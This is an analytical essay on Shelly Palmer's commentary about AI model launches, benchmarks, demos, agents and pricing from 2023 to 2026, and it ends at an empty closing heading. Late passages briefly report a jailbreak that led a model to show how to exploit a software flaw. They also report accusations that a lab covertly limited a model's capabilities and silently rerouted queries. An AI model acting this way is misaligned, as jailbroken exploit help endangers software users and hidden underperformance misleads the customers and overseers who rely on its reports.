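# Shelly Palmer's Commentary on AI Model Releases and Competition Among AI Labs, 2023 to 2026

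## Palmer's newsletter and the launches of 2023

Shelly Palmer is an American media professor and consultant who writes a daily newsletter on technology and business. He wrote about the launch of GPT-4, a language model released in March 2023 by OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. He went on to cover the main releases from OpenAI and its competitors (Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft) through late 2026. His readers are largely business people who want to know whether a new model matters to their company and what to do about it. Palmer often wrote before many people outside the lab had used the model, so his posts show what an informed observer made of the companies' claims at the time.

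Palmer came to AI from media and marketing. He is chief executive of The Palmer Group, a consulting practice that advises Fortune 500 companies on technology, media and marketing. In October 2021, Syracuse University appointed him Professor of Advanced Media in Residence at its Newhouse School of Public Communications. In the university's announcement, *Media and Tech Thought Leader Joins Newhouse as Professor of Advanced Media*, Loughlin (2021) wrote that Palmer's newsletter had more than 600,000 subscribers, the year before ChatGPT appeared. Loughlin also listed a weekly column in Adweek, regular commentary on CNN and CNBC, and five books, including an executive's guide to blockchain.

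Palmer states on each post that nobody sponsored it, but he sells advice on the subject he writes about. At the end of an emailed post about Bard, Google's chatbot, he invited readers to take his free online course for executives and to ask about a "lunch and learn" for their management team. His firm later promoted the AI agents he calls claws to companies. This business gives him no reason to prefer one lab to another, but it does give him a reason to conclude that AI is important and that companies need help with it. Some of his verdicts from 2023 fit that conclusion well.

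Palmer's March 2023 post on GPT-4 does not mention AI assistance in the writing, but he disclosed such assistance in his November posts.

### GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo

GPT-4 was the leading general-purpose AI model of its day, and it accepted images as well as text. Palmer's post "GPT-4 is Here" combines a "wow" with fear of what people might do with the model. He resolves the tension by arguing that technology is neither good nor bad, which shifts responsibility to its users. Few readers would object to that view, but it gives executives little help in deciding which misuses to prepare for.

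Palmer based his verdict on GPT-4's abilities largely on OpenAI's announcement video, and the company could leave failed attempts out of it. This did little harm in March 2023, because paying ChatGPT subscribers could try GPT-4 themselves on launch day. Nine months later Albergotti (2023), in *Google takes on OpenAI with release of Gemini model*, reported that companies working with AI regarded GPT-4, with few exceptions, as the undisputed winner, based mainly on their own use of it. Their experience supported Palmer's enthusiasm with better evidence than he had when he wrote.

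OpenAI followed with GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, and here Palmer picked out details of a different sort. One was the longer context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Developers measure it in tokens, pieces of text that are often only part of a word, and OpenAI also bills by the token. GPT-4 Turbo's window held 128,000 tokens, or about 300 pages by Albergotti's estimate. A lawyer could put a long contract into a single prompt instead of feeding it to the model in sections. (Whether the model then makes good use of page 140 is a separate matter, which the size of the window does not settle.)

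Palmer also welcomed the end of manual feature selection. Before the update, ChatGPT subscribers had to choose from a menu whether to search the web, analyse a file or draw a picture. Afterwards, the software selected the feature automatically. OpenAI also promised to defend its business customers, and to pay their costs, if someone sued them for copyright infringement over the model's output.

A buyer would notice these things, which have little to do with how well GPT-4 Turbo reasons. A customer could check each one against the product or the contract without relying on a video. The indemnity probably mattered most to the large companies that Palmer advises, since a legal department can hold up a purchase however good the model is.

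### Copilot and the skill of the user

In 2023, Microsoft put OpenAI's models into Copilot, an assistant for its office software and other products. Microsoft's 5 December announcement, *Celebrating the first year of Copilot with significant new innovations* (2023), promised users GPT-4 Turbo within weeks. The company also cited survey data in which Copilot made people faster overall at tasks like searching and writing.

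Palmer argued that productivity tools of this kind become standard, and that the skill of the user then decides who benefits. The reasoning is familiar from earlier office software. If every competitor can rent the same assistant, having it gives no company an edge, and the remaining difference is how well their staff use it. Microsoft's survey neither supports nor weakens this argument, because an overall gain in speed could come from a few skilled users or from everyone.

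The argument depends on skilled users continuing to get better results from the tool. An assistant that responds as well to a vague request as to a careful one would narrow the gap between users. The change Palmer had just praised in ChatGPT was a small step in that direction, because the software took over a choice that practised users used to make. Palmer also had an interest in the answer because he teaches executives to use generative AI, but he was probably right about the tools of 2023, which were sensitive to the wording of a request.

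### Gemini: the benchmark claim

Google announced Gemini on 6 December 2023. In November, the board of its rival OpenAI had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company had come close to dissolving before it took him back. Google's researchers had made the 2017 breakthrough on which ChatGPT depends, but OpenAI and Microsoft had turned the idea into products. For Gemini, Google drew on DeepMind, a company it had acquired in 2014 whose aim was artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The labs define AGI differently; Albergotti defined it as human-level intelligence in most tasks.

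Gemini came in three sizes, Nano, Pro and Ultra. Google's main claim was that Ultra beat all other models on 30 of 32 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks that developers use to score and compare models. GPT-4 had led on most of these benchmarks. Palmer dismissed the claim as engineers showing off.

The details support much of this brisk dismissal. The most prominent result in Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), is Ultra's score of 90.04% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects. The previous best was 86.4%, and the exam's makers put human experts at 89.8%. To reach its score, Ultra wrote out its reasoning many times for each question, for example 8 or 32 times, and the final answer drew on the agreement among the attempts. When Google's researchers tested Ultra in the more usual way, with five worked examples and no repeated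 attempts, it scored 83.7%, below the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 under those conditions. On 150 questions from American mathematics competitions, Ultra solved 32% and GPT-4 30%, a difference of three questions.

So Ultra was a serious competitor to GPT-4, but the count of 30 out of 32 made its lead look more solid than it was. Albergotti was cautious for another reason. He wrote that companies judge models by their own needs, and nobody could say how well Gemini would meet those needs until companies had tried it. He thought both GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were more than most businesses required, since smaller, cheaper models often did the job equally well. Some of that year's smaller models, such as Meta's Llama, were open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters so that others can run and modify the model.

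Palmer expected Google's advantage to come from integration with its own products, and the launch gave grounds for this. Google immediately put a version of Gemini Pro into Bard and planned to bring the models to its search engine and most of its other products. It could also build a leading model in-house, whereas Microsoft depended on OpenAI. TheWrap's *Google’s Gemini Marketing Trick* adds that many business customers already kept their data with Google's cloud service. On this reasoning, a few points on an exam matter less than whether the model is already in the software people use at work.

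GPT-4 kept one practical lead that day. According to Albergotti, Gemini could take in only about a quarter as much text in a single prompt, or roughly 75 pages by his count. He was more hopeful about agents, which are models set up to carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a code editor. Even GPT-4 was not yet good enough for the start-ups that wanted to build agents, and he wondered whether Gemini's ability to handle images and sound might help.

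### Gemini: the demonstration video

Palmer was sceptical about the benchmarks but called the demos amazing. In Google's video, a person appears to talk to Gemini while the model watches their hands. It identifies a squiggle, follows the drawing as it turns into a duck, and offers facts about ducks. According to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, the video drew 1.6 million views on YouTube.

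Gemini had done all of this from still images and typed prompts that Google's staff had given it, not by listening or watching. Alexander Chen, a creative director at Google, explained this in *How it's Made* (2023), a post that the company published alongside the video. He reproduced many of the prompts, which show how much help the model had.

In one sequence the model recognises a game of rock, paper, scissors. Chen first gave Gemini photographs of the hand positions one at a time. It described the open hand correctly, but took the fist for a person knocking on a wooden door and read the two extended fingers as the number two. He then put the photographs into one prompt, asked what he was doing, and hinted that it was a game. This time Gemini answered correctly. This is respectable reasoning about images, but it is much easier than recognising the game in a video without a hint.

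The ball and cups trick needed more preparation. Chen typed out the rules, numbered the cups and provided a notation for the ball's position. He then worked through two swaps as examples, moving the ball from cup 3 to cup 2 and then to cup 1. For the next swap, Gemini identified from the images that cups 1 and 3 had changed places and correctly answered that the ball was back under cup 3. Chen also wrote that the model did not always get this right, and that swapping two empty cups could cause errors.

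Palmer was not the only one impressed. Albergotti, a technology editor whom Google had briefed, described Gemini as able to watch a video of a man imitating the bullet-dodging scene from *The Matrix*. In Chen's post, the model received a few still frames of what looks like the same charade, with an instruction to guess the film.

When the method became widely known, Palmer published a second post titled "Yes, Google Cheated". Many developers had reacted in the same way. According to TheWrap, Google had turned typed text into speech and still images into moving video, made the answers faster and shorter than the real ones, and used briefer prompts in the video than those in Chen's post. Investors seem to have minded less, and shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 5% after the announcement.

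Google denied misleading anyone. Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge of Bard, told a conference on 11 December that the video was "completely real". Robison (2023) reported in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* that she said all the prompts and responses were genuine. She added that Google had shortened parts for brevity and had said so in the information about the video. Oriol Vinyals, a vice president at DeepMind, made a similar case, saying the aim was to inspire developers. He also posted a recording in which some of the brief prompts worked as well as the long ones.

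This defence covers part of the complaint. Vinyals had evidence that the shorter prompts could work, and Google had disclosed that it had cut the answers and reduced the delays. But Hsiao's reply concerned the words that went into and came out of the model, while the video was most striking because Gemini seemed to see and hear in real time. The law firm Kelley Drye later described the video's notices as a line at the start about shortened sequences and a fuller note under the video, behind a "more" button, with a link to Chen's post. Only a viewer who followed the link would learn about the still images and the typed prompts. "Cheated" is harsh, given that Google published its method on the same day, but it is close to accurate for the video on its own.

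Palmer dismissed Gemini's benchmark scores and trusted the demos, which were weaker evidence. The scores came with enough detail for a careful reader to see their limits. A demo can show that a model did something at least once, under conditions its maker arranged. To judge more than that, a viewer has to know exactly what the model received, how long it took to respond and how often it failed. Chen's post described the inputs fairly well and touched on failures in the case of the cups, but did not establish the response time.

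The surest check is to use the model, as people could with GPT-4 in March. They could not do this with Gemini Ultra in December because Google held it back until the following year. The public could use Bard, but it ran on a different model, Gemini Pro, so trying it could not show whether the video was true. Robison placed Gemini Pro at roughly the level of GPT-3.5, the older and weaker OpenAI model behind the original ChatGPT.

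The next year, the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for US advertising, opened an inquiry into whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responded to voice and video, and how quickly. According to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024), Google agreed to unlist the video so that it would no longer appear in searches, and the division closed the case without ruling on the merits. People can still watch the video next to Chen's explanation, where the division had no concern that it would mislead them.

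## Hands-on verdicts and a wider field, 2024 to mid-2025

Google released Gemini Ultra to the public in February 2024, two months after announcing it. The company also merged its Bard chatbot with Duet, its AI assistant for office work, under the name Gemini. Palmer reported in *Google Says* that most people would use the mid-sized Gemini Pro. Ultra came with a $20 monthly plan that included two terabytes of online storage. Owners of Android phones could make Gemini their default assistant.

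These arrangements fit Palmer's view that Google's strength lay in its other products. People who wanted more storage got one of the leading models with it, and Android users did not have to go to a chatbot's website. He took the investment as a sign that Google meant to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine.

Palmer was less careful about the model itself. He told readers that Ultra excelled at coding and logical problems, but he described no test of either. He also passed on the opinion of Sissie Hsiao, who had defended the demo video in December and now called Gemini conversational, multimodal (able to handle more than one kind of input, such as text, images and audio) and useful. By then, anyone could pay $20 and test Ultra on a few photographs. Palmer wrote this post from Las Vegas, where he had just interviewed an advertising executive, and he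 wrote several others from airport terminals. That may help explain why his launch posts often contain more of the company's account than his own.

### GPT-4o and the 70-page contract

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and this time Palmer used the model before judging it. In *GPT-4o is starting to p*** me off*, he reported good results with a dense spreadsheet of employee data. He could drag the file into ChatGPT and ask what there was to learn from it. When he set out some variables in a well-written prompt, the answers were about as good as GPT-4's and came a bit faster.

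ChatGPT was more likely than not to return nonsense when given a well-structured, 70-page contract with numbered paragraphs. It invented quotations, gave reference numbers that did not match the original, and referred to material that was not in it. The older GPT-4, which subscribers could still select, made the same kind of mistake but performed much better. Palmer concluded that users would be better off reading the contract themselves, since they would have to check even a plausible answer word by word.

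OpenAI had advertised long documents as a strength since GPT-4 Turbo, and Palmer's contract would have filled less than a quarter of GPT-4o's context window, but the answers were still wrong. However, Palmer was testing the model inside ChatGPT, where the surrounding software, which developers call a harness, determines how an uploaded file reaches the model and how much of it does. The harness may have caused some of the invented quotations. The comparison with GPT-4 is fairer because both models ran inside the same product.

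Palmer did not publish the contract, his prompts or a count of failures, so nobody could repeat the test exactly. But he named a task, described what went wrong and compared the new model with the one it was meant to improve on, which was more useful than anything he had offered about Gemini Ultra. A legal department could try the same task on its own contract in an afternoon.

Palmer added that such inventions were not unique to OpenAI, and that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, were wrong too often to rely on. He advised checking the work. This is sound advice, but checking takes much longer in one of his two examples than in the other. An analyst can recompute a spreadsheet total in a minute, but a lawyer has to read the whole contract to confirm that a summary has left nothing out, so the model saves no time.

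### The "Dear Sydney" advertisement

That summer, the press widely quoted Palmer's criticism of how Google advertised Gemini, rather than of how well the model worked. During the Olympics, Google ran "Dear Sydney", a commercial in which a father asks Gemini to help his daughter write a fan letter to the American hurdler Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Google's Olympics ad was designed to be uplifting*, quoted Palmer's objection that the father was teaching the girl to rely on AI instead of learning to express herself. A day after his first essay on the commercial, Palmer wrote in *I Can't Believe 'Dear Sydney' is Still in Heavy Rotation* that nobody should ever use AI in this way.

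The trade publication MediaPost traced the outrage to Palmer's essay, though Quiroz-Gutierrez also found plenty of it on Reddit. Google replied that the ad showed Gemini giving a writer a starting point. Fortune's *Google scraps its Olympic Gemini ad after viewers revolt* (2024) reported that the company had withdrawn it by 2 August. The ad had tested well, scoring 4.4 out of 5.9 with System1, a firm that measures how much a commercial is likely to help a brand grow.

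That score does not measure what a child loses when software writes her letter, which was Palmer's concern. A fan letter is valuable because the fan wrote it, even with spelling mistakes. "Ever" is too strong, since the father could have used Gemini to prompt the girl with questions. But in the ad he had it write the whole letter, including her joke ("sorry, not sorry"). Palmer's own use of AI in his newsletter does not weaken his point, because he has already learned to write.

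### Anthropic becomes a practical choice

Palmer had listed Anthropic among Google's rivals in February. In August 2024, he wrote in *Opening AI's Black Box* that the company had done something different by publishing the system prompts of its chatbot Claude. A system prompt is a standing set of instructions that the developer places before the user's input. Palmer explained that Claude's included restrictions, such as a ban on recognising faces, and character traits, such as curiosity and impartiality.

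Palmer approved of the step, which he thought showed the importance of human oversight, and told readers to study the whole prompt, dated 12 July. He was right that it was worth reading, since a company writing instructions for its own chatbot could learn from Anthropic's. But the prompt is limited evidence of oversight. It shows what Anthropic told Claude to do, not how often Claude complies or what effect training has. Palmer himself mentioned training as another way to get a model to behave as expected.

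In the same newsletter he reminded readers that GPT-4, Gemini, Claude and Llama were impressive but "not experts in your business", and that companies had to supply their own data. Three months later Anthropic announced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for supplying that data by connecting AI models to outside sources such as document stores and business software.

A shared standard reduces the number of connections engineers have to build. If a company wants three AI assistants to reach ten data sources, a separate link for every pair means 30 links. With the standard, engineers adapt each assistant and each source once, for a total of 13 adaptations. Adding a fourth assistant then takes one more adaptation instead of ten more links.

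In *Anthropic introduces Model Context Protocol*, Palmer repeatedly attributed the company's claims to Anthropic rather than endorsing them. He wrote that MCP's value would depend on how many companies adopted it and how well it performed in practice. OpenAI and Google both announced support for it in 2025, which largely settled the question of adoption. Drawing on his consulting work, Palmer also wrote that connecting data to AI is easier than getting permission to connect it. MCP reduces the engineering work, but someone in the company still has to decide whether to give the model access to data such as payroll records.

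Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and then gave its paying users web search. In *Claude just got Internet access*, Palmer argued that this apparently minor feature was huge. He wrote that heavy chatbot users considered ChatGPT the best overall but preferred Claude for writing. Claude had lacked ChatGPT's ability to search the web, and for people using an ordinary chat window, he wrote, "convenience always wins". Claude could now search too, and it provided citations so that users could check its statements.

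Palmer changed his keyboard shortcuts and wondered how long ChatGPT would take to win back its place. Readers can learn more from this change than from further praise, because he had to live with it every day. But it is one person's habit, and he writes for a living and was already inclined to think highly of Claude's prose. An office that mainly analyses spreadsheets might have seen no reason to switch.

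If a missing search button could keep people from a model they liked better, then the best model won't necessarily win the most users, and a lead based on features is easy to lose. Palmer seems to have accepted both conclusions. Anthropic closed the gap with a search setting that users could turn on in their profiles.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1

Palmer did not mention having used GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. His commentary, *GPT-4.5*, attributes nearly all its praise for the model to OpenAI, which said the model was better at reasoning in several steps, more creative, better at keeping track of long conversations and safer.

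OpenAI billed GPT-4.5 as its last model without chain of thought, the technique in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. The company already used that technique in its o-series, which included o1 and o3, and expected it to become a core capability. Palmer did not ask how GPT-4.5 compared with o1, though a buyer with hard problems to solve would have wanted to know. He mentioned the o-series only when quoting Sam Altman, who planned to combine it with the GPT line. Palmer's title, "The last LLM", also went further than OpenAI had, since the o-series models are large language models (LLMs) too. In a postscript he asked whether the phrase was true, and promised to explore the question at a conference he was helping to produce.

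He was more useful on cost. He reported OpenAI's estimate that GPT-4.5 was at least 30 times as expensive to run as GPT-4o, and asked where the power and chips would come from. He answered that GPT-5 would solve the problem, because Altman wanted a system that would reason at length only when needed. Such a system could save computing on easy questions, but a very large model would still be expensive to run, and within two months OpenAI announced that developers would lose access to GPT-4.5 in July.

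OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025 for developers only. Palmer's *OpenAI launches GPT-4.1* again listed the company's figures: the model could take in up to a million tokens, about eight times as many as GPT-4o, and was 40% faster. On coding benchmarks, it scored 21% higher than GPT-4o and 27% higher than GPT-4.5.

Palmer did not say whether the 21% improvement was in percentage points or relative to the old score. A rise from 40 to 61, for example, is 21 percentage points but a relative gain of more than 50%. He wrote that input costs had fallen by 80% and, in the next sentence, that the model was 26% cheaper than GPT-4o, without reconciling the two figures. He also wrote that GPT-4.1 was replacing GPT-4, which OpenAI was about to remove from ChatGPT, although he had just said GPT-4.1 would not appear there.

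This time Palmer did try the model, spending a few hours with GPT-4.1 the night before he wrote. The code editor Windsurf was offering a week of free access, and he stated that he had no financial relationship with the company. He was enthusiastic about "vibe-coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and the model writes it. His praise was for the activity, and he did not report what he had built, whether it worked or whether GPT-4o would have built it as well, so his subheading ("faster, cheaper and smarter") still rested on OpenAI's numbers.

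Palmer could have run a better test by giving GPT-4.1 the 70-page contract in which he had caught GPT-4o inventing clauses a year earlier. That would have checked OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.1 understood long texts better than GPT-4o, the claim that mattered most to his corporate readers.

### DeepSeek and the open-weight models

Buyers had another reason to think about cost in early 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, had released two open-weight models, V3 and R1, and reported training them cheaply. Case Western Reserve University described R1 as on a par with leading models such as GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1 is a closer comparison because, like R1, it reasons at length before answering. Shares in Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, fell 17% in one day as investors reconsidered how many chips the industry would need.

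Much of the argument was about whether DeepSeek's low costs were a real breakthrough, a marketing stunt or too good to be true. In *Missing the AI forest for the synthetic trees*, Palmer suggested that all of these questions might miss the point. That was a reasonable position for his readers, because a company that uses a model pays to run it, and whether the developer spent $6 million or $600 million on training makes no direct difference to the bill. Nvidia's shareholders had to care about training costs, because cheaper training might mean lower demand for chips.

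Meta's Llama was the best-known American family of open-weight models, but Palmer wrote little about it in his posts on these launches beyond including it in his August 2024 list. Open-weight models push prices down because any hosting company can offer them, and competition among the hosts moves the price towards the cost of the computing. A lab with a closed model of similar quality then finds it hard to charge much more. A business can also run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending confidential data to another company, which could ease the problem of permission that Palmer met in his consulting. The business must then run and secure the model itself. These issues returned in 2026, when the labs and their critics argued over whether open-weight models should face restrictions.

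### How long a model can work

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Palmer singled out a coding task on which the model had worked for seven hours. He connected it with his earlier projection of how long models would be able to work. Most of the launch claims he had covered until then concerned the quality of answers. Long runs matter because a model that can keep working without help is closer to an agent that could take on a whole job for a manager.

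However, seven hours of running time is hard to interpret. A slow model takes longer than a fast one to do the same work, and a model can run for hours without making progress. One successful run, like a demo, also doesn't show how many other runs failed.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed a more careful measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Its researchers rate each task by how long it takes human professionals, then find the task length at which a model working on its own succeeds half the time. The time the model takes does not count. By this measure, the length of task that leading models could complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR extrapolated that in under five years agents would handle a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

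In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest figure in METR's tests of software tasks, at about five hours, according to *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, an essay by a member of METR's staff. That figure is the time a person would need, whereas the earlier seven-hour figure for Opus 4 is the time the model spent running, so the lower number does not show a decline. The staff member had made forecasts for 2026 in mid-January and within weeks found those for software much too conservative.

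By April the figure had tripled. Griffin (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6 gets closer to automating an entire day*, reported METR's result for the next model as nearly 15 hours. At one doubling every seven months, an increase of that size would have taken about eleven months. Griffin wrote that Opus 4.6 could complete such tasks "reliably", which overstates the result because the measure requires success only half the time. A manager who gives an agent two days of an engineer's work at that success rate still needs someone to check whether the result is usable.

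METR's measurements therefore support those who expected in 2025 that models would soon take on much longer jobs, at least in software, where a test can often show whether the job is done. They do not confirm any forecast stated in hours of unattended running, which METR does not measure. Palmer was following the right trend in May 2025, but the seven-hour run was poor evidence of the trend's pace.

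## Prices, agents and AGI claims, mid-2025 to late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and Palmer used it for about five hours before giving an opinion. *Five hours with GPT-5* describes how he tried it on the kind of work he does for clients. He asked for a workshop agenda, did unrelated work for some hours, and then told GPT-5 to "make it a half-day". It produced the shorter version without being given the original again. When he cut the budget for a three-month marketing pilot, it revised its existing plan, whereas earlier models had tended to start over. When he asked for talking points, it also added a slide order and a decent opening joke.

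When Palmer asked GPT-5 about an obscure regulation, it replied only that it had no reliable information. A year earlier, GPT-4o had invented clauses in Palmer's contract, so a model that says when it lacks reliable information would be an improvement for a legal department. But one question can't show how often GPT-5 would still make something up.

Palmer followed each observation with a technical explanation that he credited to OpenAI, such as "persistent latent state tracking" for the revised marketing plan. His tests could not confirm these explanations. A user can see that the model retained the agenda but not how, and the ChatGPT software around the model may have helped by retrieving earlier text. OpenAI publicly described GPT-5 in plainer terms, as a system in which a router sends easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a model that reasons at length.

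Palmer's first impression, which he called unscientific, was that GPT-5 could keep up with him. He was less enthusiastic later that month in *GPT‑5’s promises vs. performance*, which introduced the longer essay "Five Days with GPT-5". He wrote that the model was faster and "occasionally stunning", but also more rigid, more opaque and more expensive to run at scale. In February he had expected GPT-5 to solve OpenAI's cost problem, but even with a router, total costs can rise if many more people start getting long answers to hard questions.

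The launch also went badly for reasons unrelated to the model's abilities. OpenAI removed the older models from ChatGPT, and Sam Altman had to apologise and reverse the decision. Valle (2025) noted in *GPT-5 Has Had a Rocky Start but Remains an Extraordinary Achievement* that business customers had received advance warning but ordinary users had not. Palmer's corporate readers were therefore probably better protected from the change than he was on his own subscription.

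### Wide distribution and a model held back

Goldman (2025) reported in *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout* that Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 and added it to its search engine the same day. When Google released the first Gemini, adding it to search was still only a plan. Palmer had argued in 2023 that integration with its own products would be Google's advantage, and by Gemini 3's release the company could deliver a new model to people who had never chosen a chatbot.

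Meta relied on the same advantage in April 2026. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026), the company's new model went straight into the Meta AI app and website, with Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp to follow. A "shopping mode" combined the model with data on users' interests. A Meta executive told Axios that Muse Spark was competitive with the latest models but not a new state of the art. Meta evidently thought that data and an audience other labs lacked could make a model worth launching even if it didn't lead the field.

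Anthropic, by contrast, kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its capabilities. The model was good at finding software vulnerabilities and belonged to a new tier above Opus, which Anthropic calls Mythos-class. Palmer presented the decision as a first, but the technology site EM360Tech recalled that OpenAI had initially withheld GPT-2, an early predecessor of ChatGPT's models, because people might use it to generate fake news. OpenAI later released GPT-2 and watched for misuse.

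The companies feared different kinds of harm in the two cases. People could already write fake news by hand, and GPT-2 would have made it easier to produce. A model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software could give an attacker a new means of attack. Palmer's claim would have been easier to defend if he had called Mythos Preview the most serious case so far.

### Claws

Palmer uses "claw" for an AI agent like those built on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a model schedule meetings, send emails and do other work for a person. OpenAI acquired the platform in February 2026. The next month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the company's annual conference that "every company in the world today needs to have an OpenClaw strategy", according to Semafor's *OpenClaw is coming for businesses* (2026). Palmer turned the line into his own slogan, the "Claw strategy".

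Both men stood to gain from this advice, since agents use a great deal of computing, which is good for a chip company, and Palmer's firm promotes claws to businesses. That doesn't make the advice wrong, but "every company" is sales language. A company with no repetitive office work to hand over, or with records it can't safely expose, may do well to wait.

Palmer wrote about the cost of claws in April 2026, when Anthropic began charging for outside agent software by the token instead of letting a flat subscription cover it. The reason lies in how agents work. A model keeps nothing between steps, so the software usually sends it the whole record of the job each time. Suppose each step adds 5,000 tokens to that record. The model reads 5,000 tokens at the first step, 10,000 at the second and 100,000 at the twentieth. Over 20 steps it has read 1.05 million tokens, although the record itself is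 only 100,000 tokens long. (Labs often give a discount on text that the model has just read, which reduces the bill but not the pattern.)

At the price of Claude Opus 4.8, a later model, a job that reads a million tokens and writes 200,000 costs $10. A person typing questions into a chat window rarely uses that many tokens, but an agent can do so several times a day. One such job every working day costs about $220 a month, more than the $200 Anthropic charged for its most expensive individual subscription. Under the flat fee, Anthropic was subsidizing the heaviest users of outside agents. Once it stopped, a company planning to use claws had to budget for each job instead of a fixed cost per employee.

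On 2 June, Microsoft announced its own claw, Scout, which it called an "always-on personal agent" (Microsoft, 2026). Semafor reported that Scout ran on OpenClaw. It could arrange meetings across personal and work calendars, remind people of forgotten tasks and order lunch. Microsoft said it could also file expenses, but Semafor's reporters wanted proof. Microsoft first offered Scout to a small group of customers. Most businesses had been waiting for fixes to OpenClaw's security flaws.

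Palmer covered Scout that month. Scout was good evidence that claws were moving beyond programmers, though its rollout was too limited to show how many office workers would use one. It also complicated his firm's position, because a company that gets a claw from Microsoft with its office software needs less help setting one up and, by Palmer's 2023 argument about Copilot, gains little edge from having one. The company may still need advice on what the agent should be allowed to see and do, a question Palmer had raised about the Model Context Protocol.

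### Two frontiers in two days

In June 2026 Palmer published "Two Frontiers in Two Days", his fullest treatment of what AI costs a business. By his account, Apple signed a multi-year deal to use Google's Gemini models one day, and Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 the next. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens (the text a model reads) and $50 per million output tokens (the text it writes), twice the prices of Opus 4.8.

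Palmer argued that AI labs release new models faster than large companies can sign contracts for them. A large company can take months to compare suppliers, negotiate terms and get approval. By the time the contract starts, the model it chose may no longer be the best or the best value, and a multi-year contract makes this problem worse.

The shutdown of Fable 5 soon gave his view strong support. On 12 June, days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered people inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2026) on his blog, Anthropic said that the order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and that it had to switch both models off for everyone to comply. Its other models stayed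 available.

According to a column by the law firm Steptoe, the order was based on a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's restrictions, that had led the model to point out security flaws in code and, in one case, show how to exploit one. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security flaws of its own, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

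Anthropic also changed its terms for Fable 5. It had planned to remove the model from its subscriptions and charge for it only by the token, partly because it was short of computing capacity. It then announced that its more expensive plans would include the model from 20 July, at half the usual limits. Willison (2026) attributed the change to competition, mainly from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and asked why anyone would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without Anthropic's best model. Within six weeks, a customer could have bought Fable 5, lost access to it, regained access and seen the terms change.

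Apple's deal is a less obvious example. A contract for a family of models can include later ones, so Apple would not necessarily be limited to the Gemini of June 2026, but it would still depend on how quickly Google released new models. Parekh (2026) noted in *‘Turning the Page’ in AI* that Google skipped the Gemini 3.5 Pro it had promised for June and went more than seven months without a new top model. When Gemini 4 Argon arrived on 30 September, a small group of cybersecurity partners got it first. In *Google's journey back to the AI frontier*, Oreskovic (2026) treated the launch as a comeback. A buyer tied to one lab has to wait out such gaps, although Apple may reasonably have valued a stable supply more than having the newest model every month.

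Palmer advised buyers to define their own unit of intelligence. Tokens are a poor unit because they aren't what customers want. A legal department wants a contract summary its lawyers can accept without correction, and an insurer wants a settled claim. A company that measures its cost per accepted summary or settled claim can compare any two models on the same basis and repeat the comparison when a new one appears. Most of the work is preparation, because someone has to collect past cases, agree on what a good result looks like and keep that standard fixed while the models change.

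The earlier example, a job with a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens, shows what a buyer can and can't learn from list prices. The last row uses the price of Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | $5 | $25 | $10 |
| Fable 5 | $10 | $50 | $20 |
| Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $16 |

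Output accounts for half of each bill but only a sixth of the text. The table also assumes that every model needs the same number of tokens. If Fable 5 could finish the job with half as many tokens as Opus 4.8, the two would cost the same, but a buyer would have to run the job to find out.

One of Palmer's two further claims about the price was that Anthropic still charged the Fable rate when it rerouted a query from Fable 5 to Opus. If so, a customer whose whole job went to Opus 4.8 would pay $20 for work worth $10 at the Opus rate. The average overcharge might be small. If one job in twenty were rerouted, it would be 50 cents a job, or 2.5% of the bill, though it would be larger for a company whose work triggered rerouting more often. A provider could just as easily charge for the model that answers as for the one the customer requested, so buyers would do better to get the rule in writing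 and check it against an itemised invoice than to rely on a newsletter.

Customers had some reason to be suspicious that week. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers and developers had accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". Customers who don't know that a model is holding back, or that another model is answering, can't tell what they are getting for the higher price. Palmer's unit of intelligence would help, since a hidden limit would show up as worse results on the customer's test cases.

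Palmer also claimed that "Nothing got cheaper". That was true relative to Opus 4.8, since the best model most companies could buy now cost twice as much. But Fable 5 reportedly cost half as much as Mythos Preview, so the price of a very capable Claude did fall for the few organisations with access to that model. His claim was too broad as a statement about the market, and it was soon out of date, because by November Fable 5.2 cost a fifth less than Fable 5.

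### GPT-6 Astra's scores

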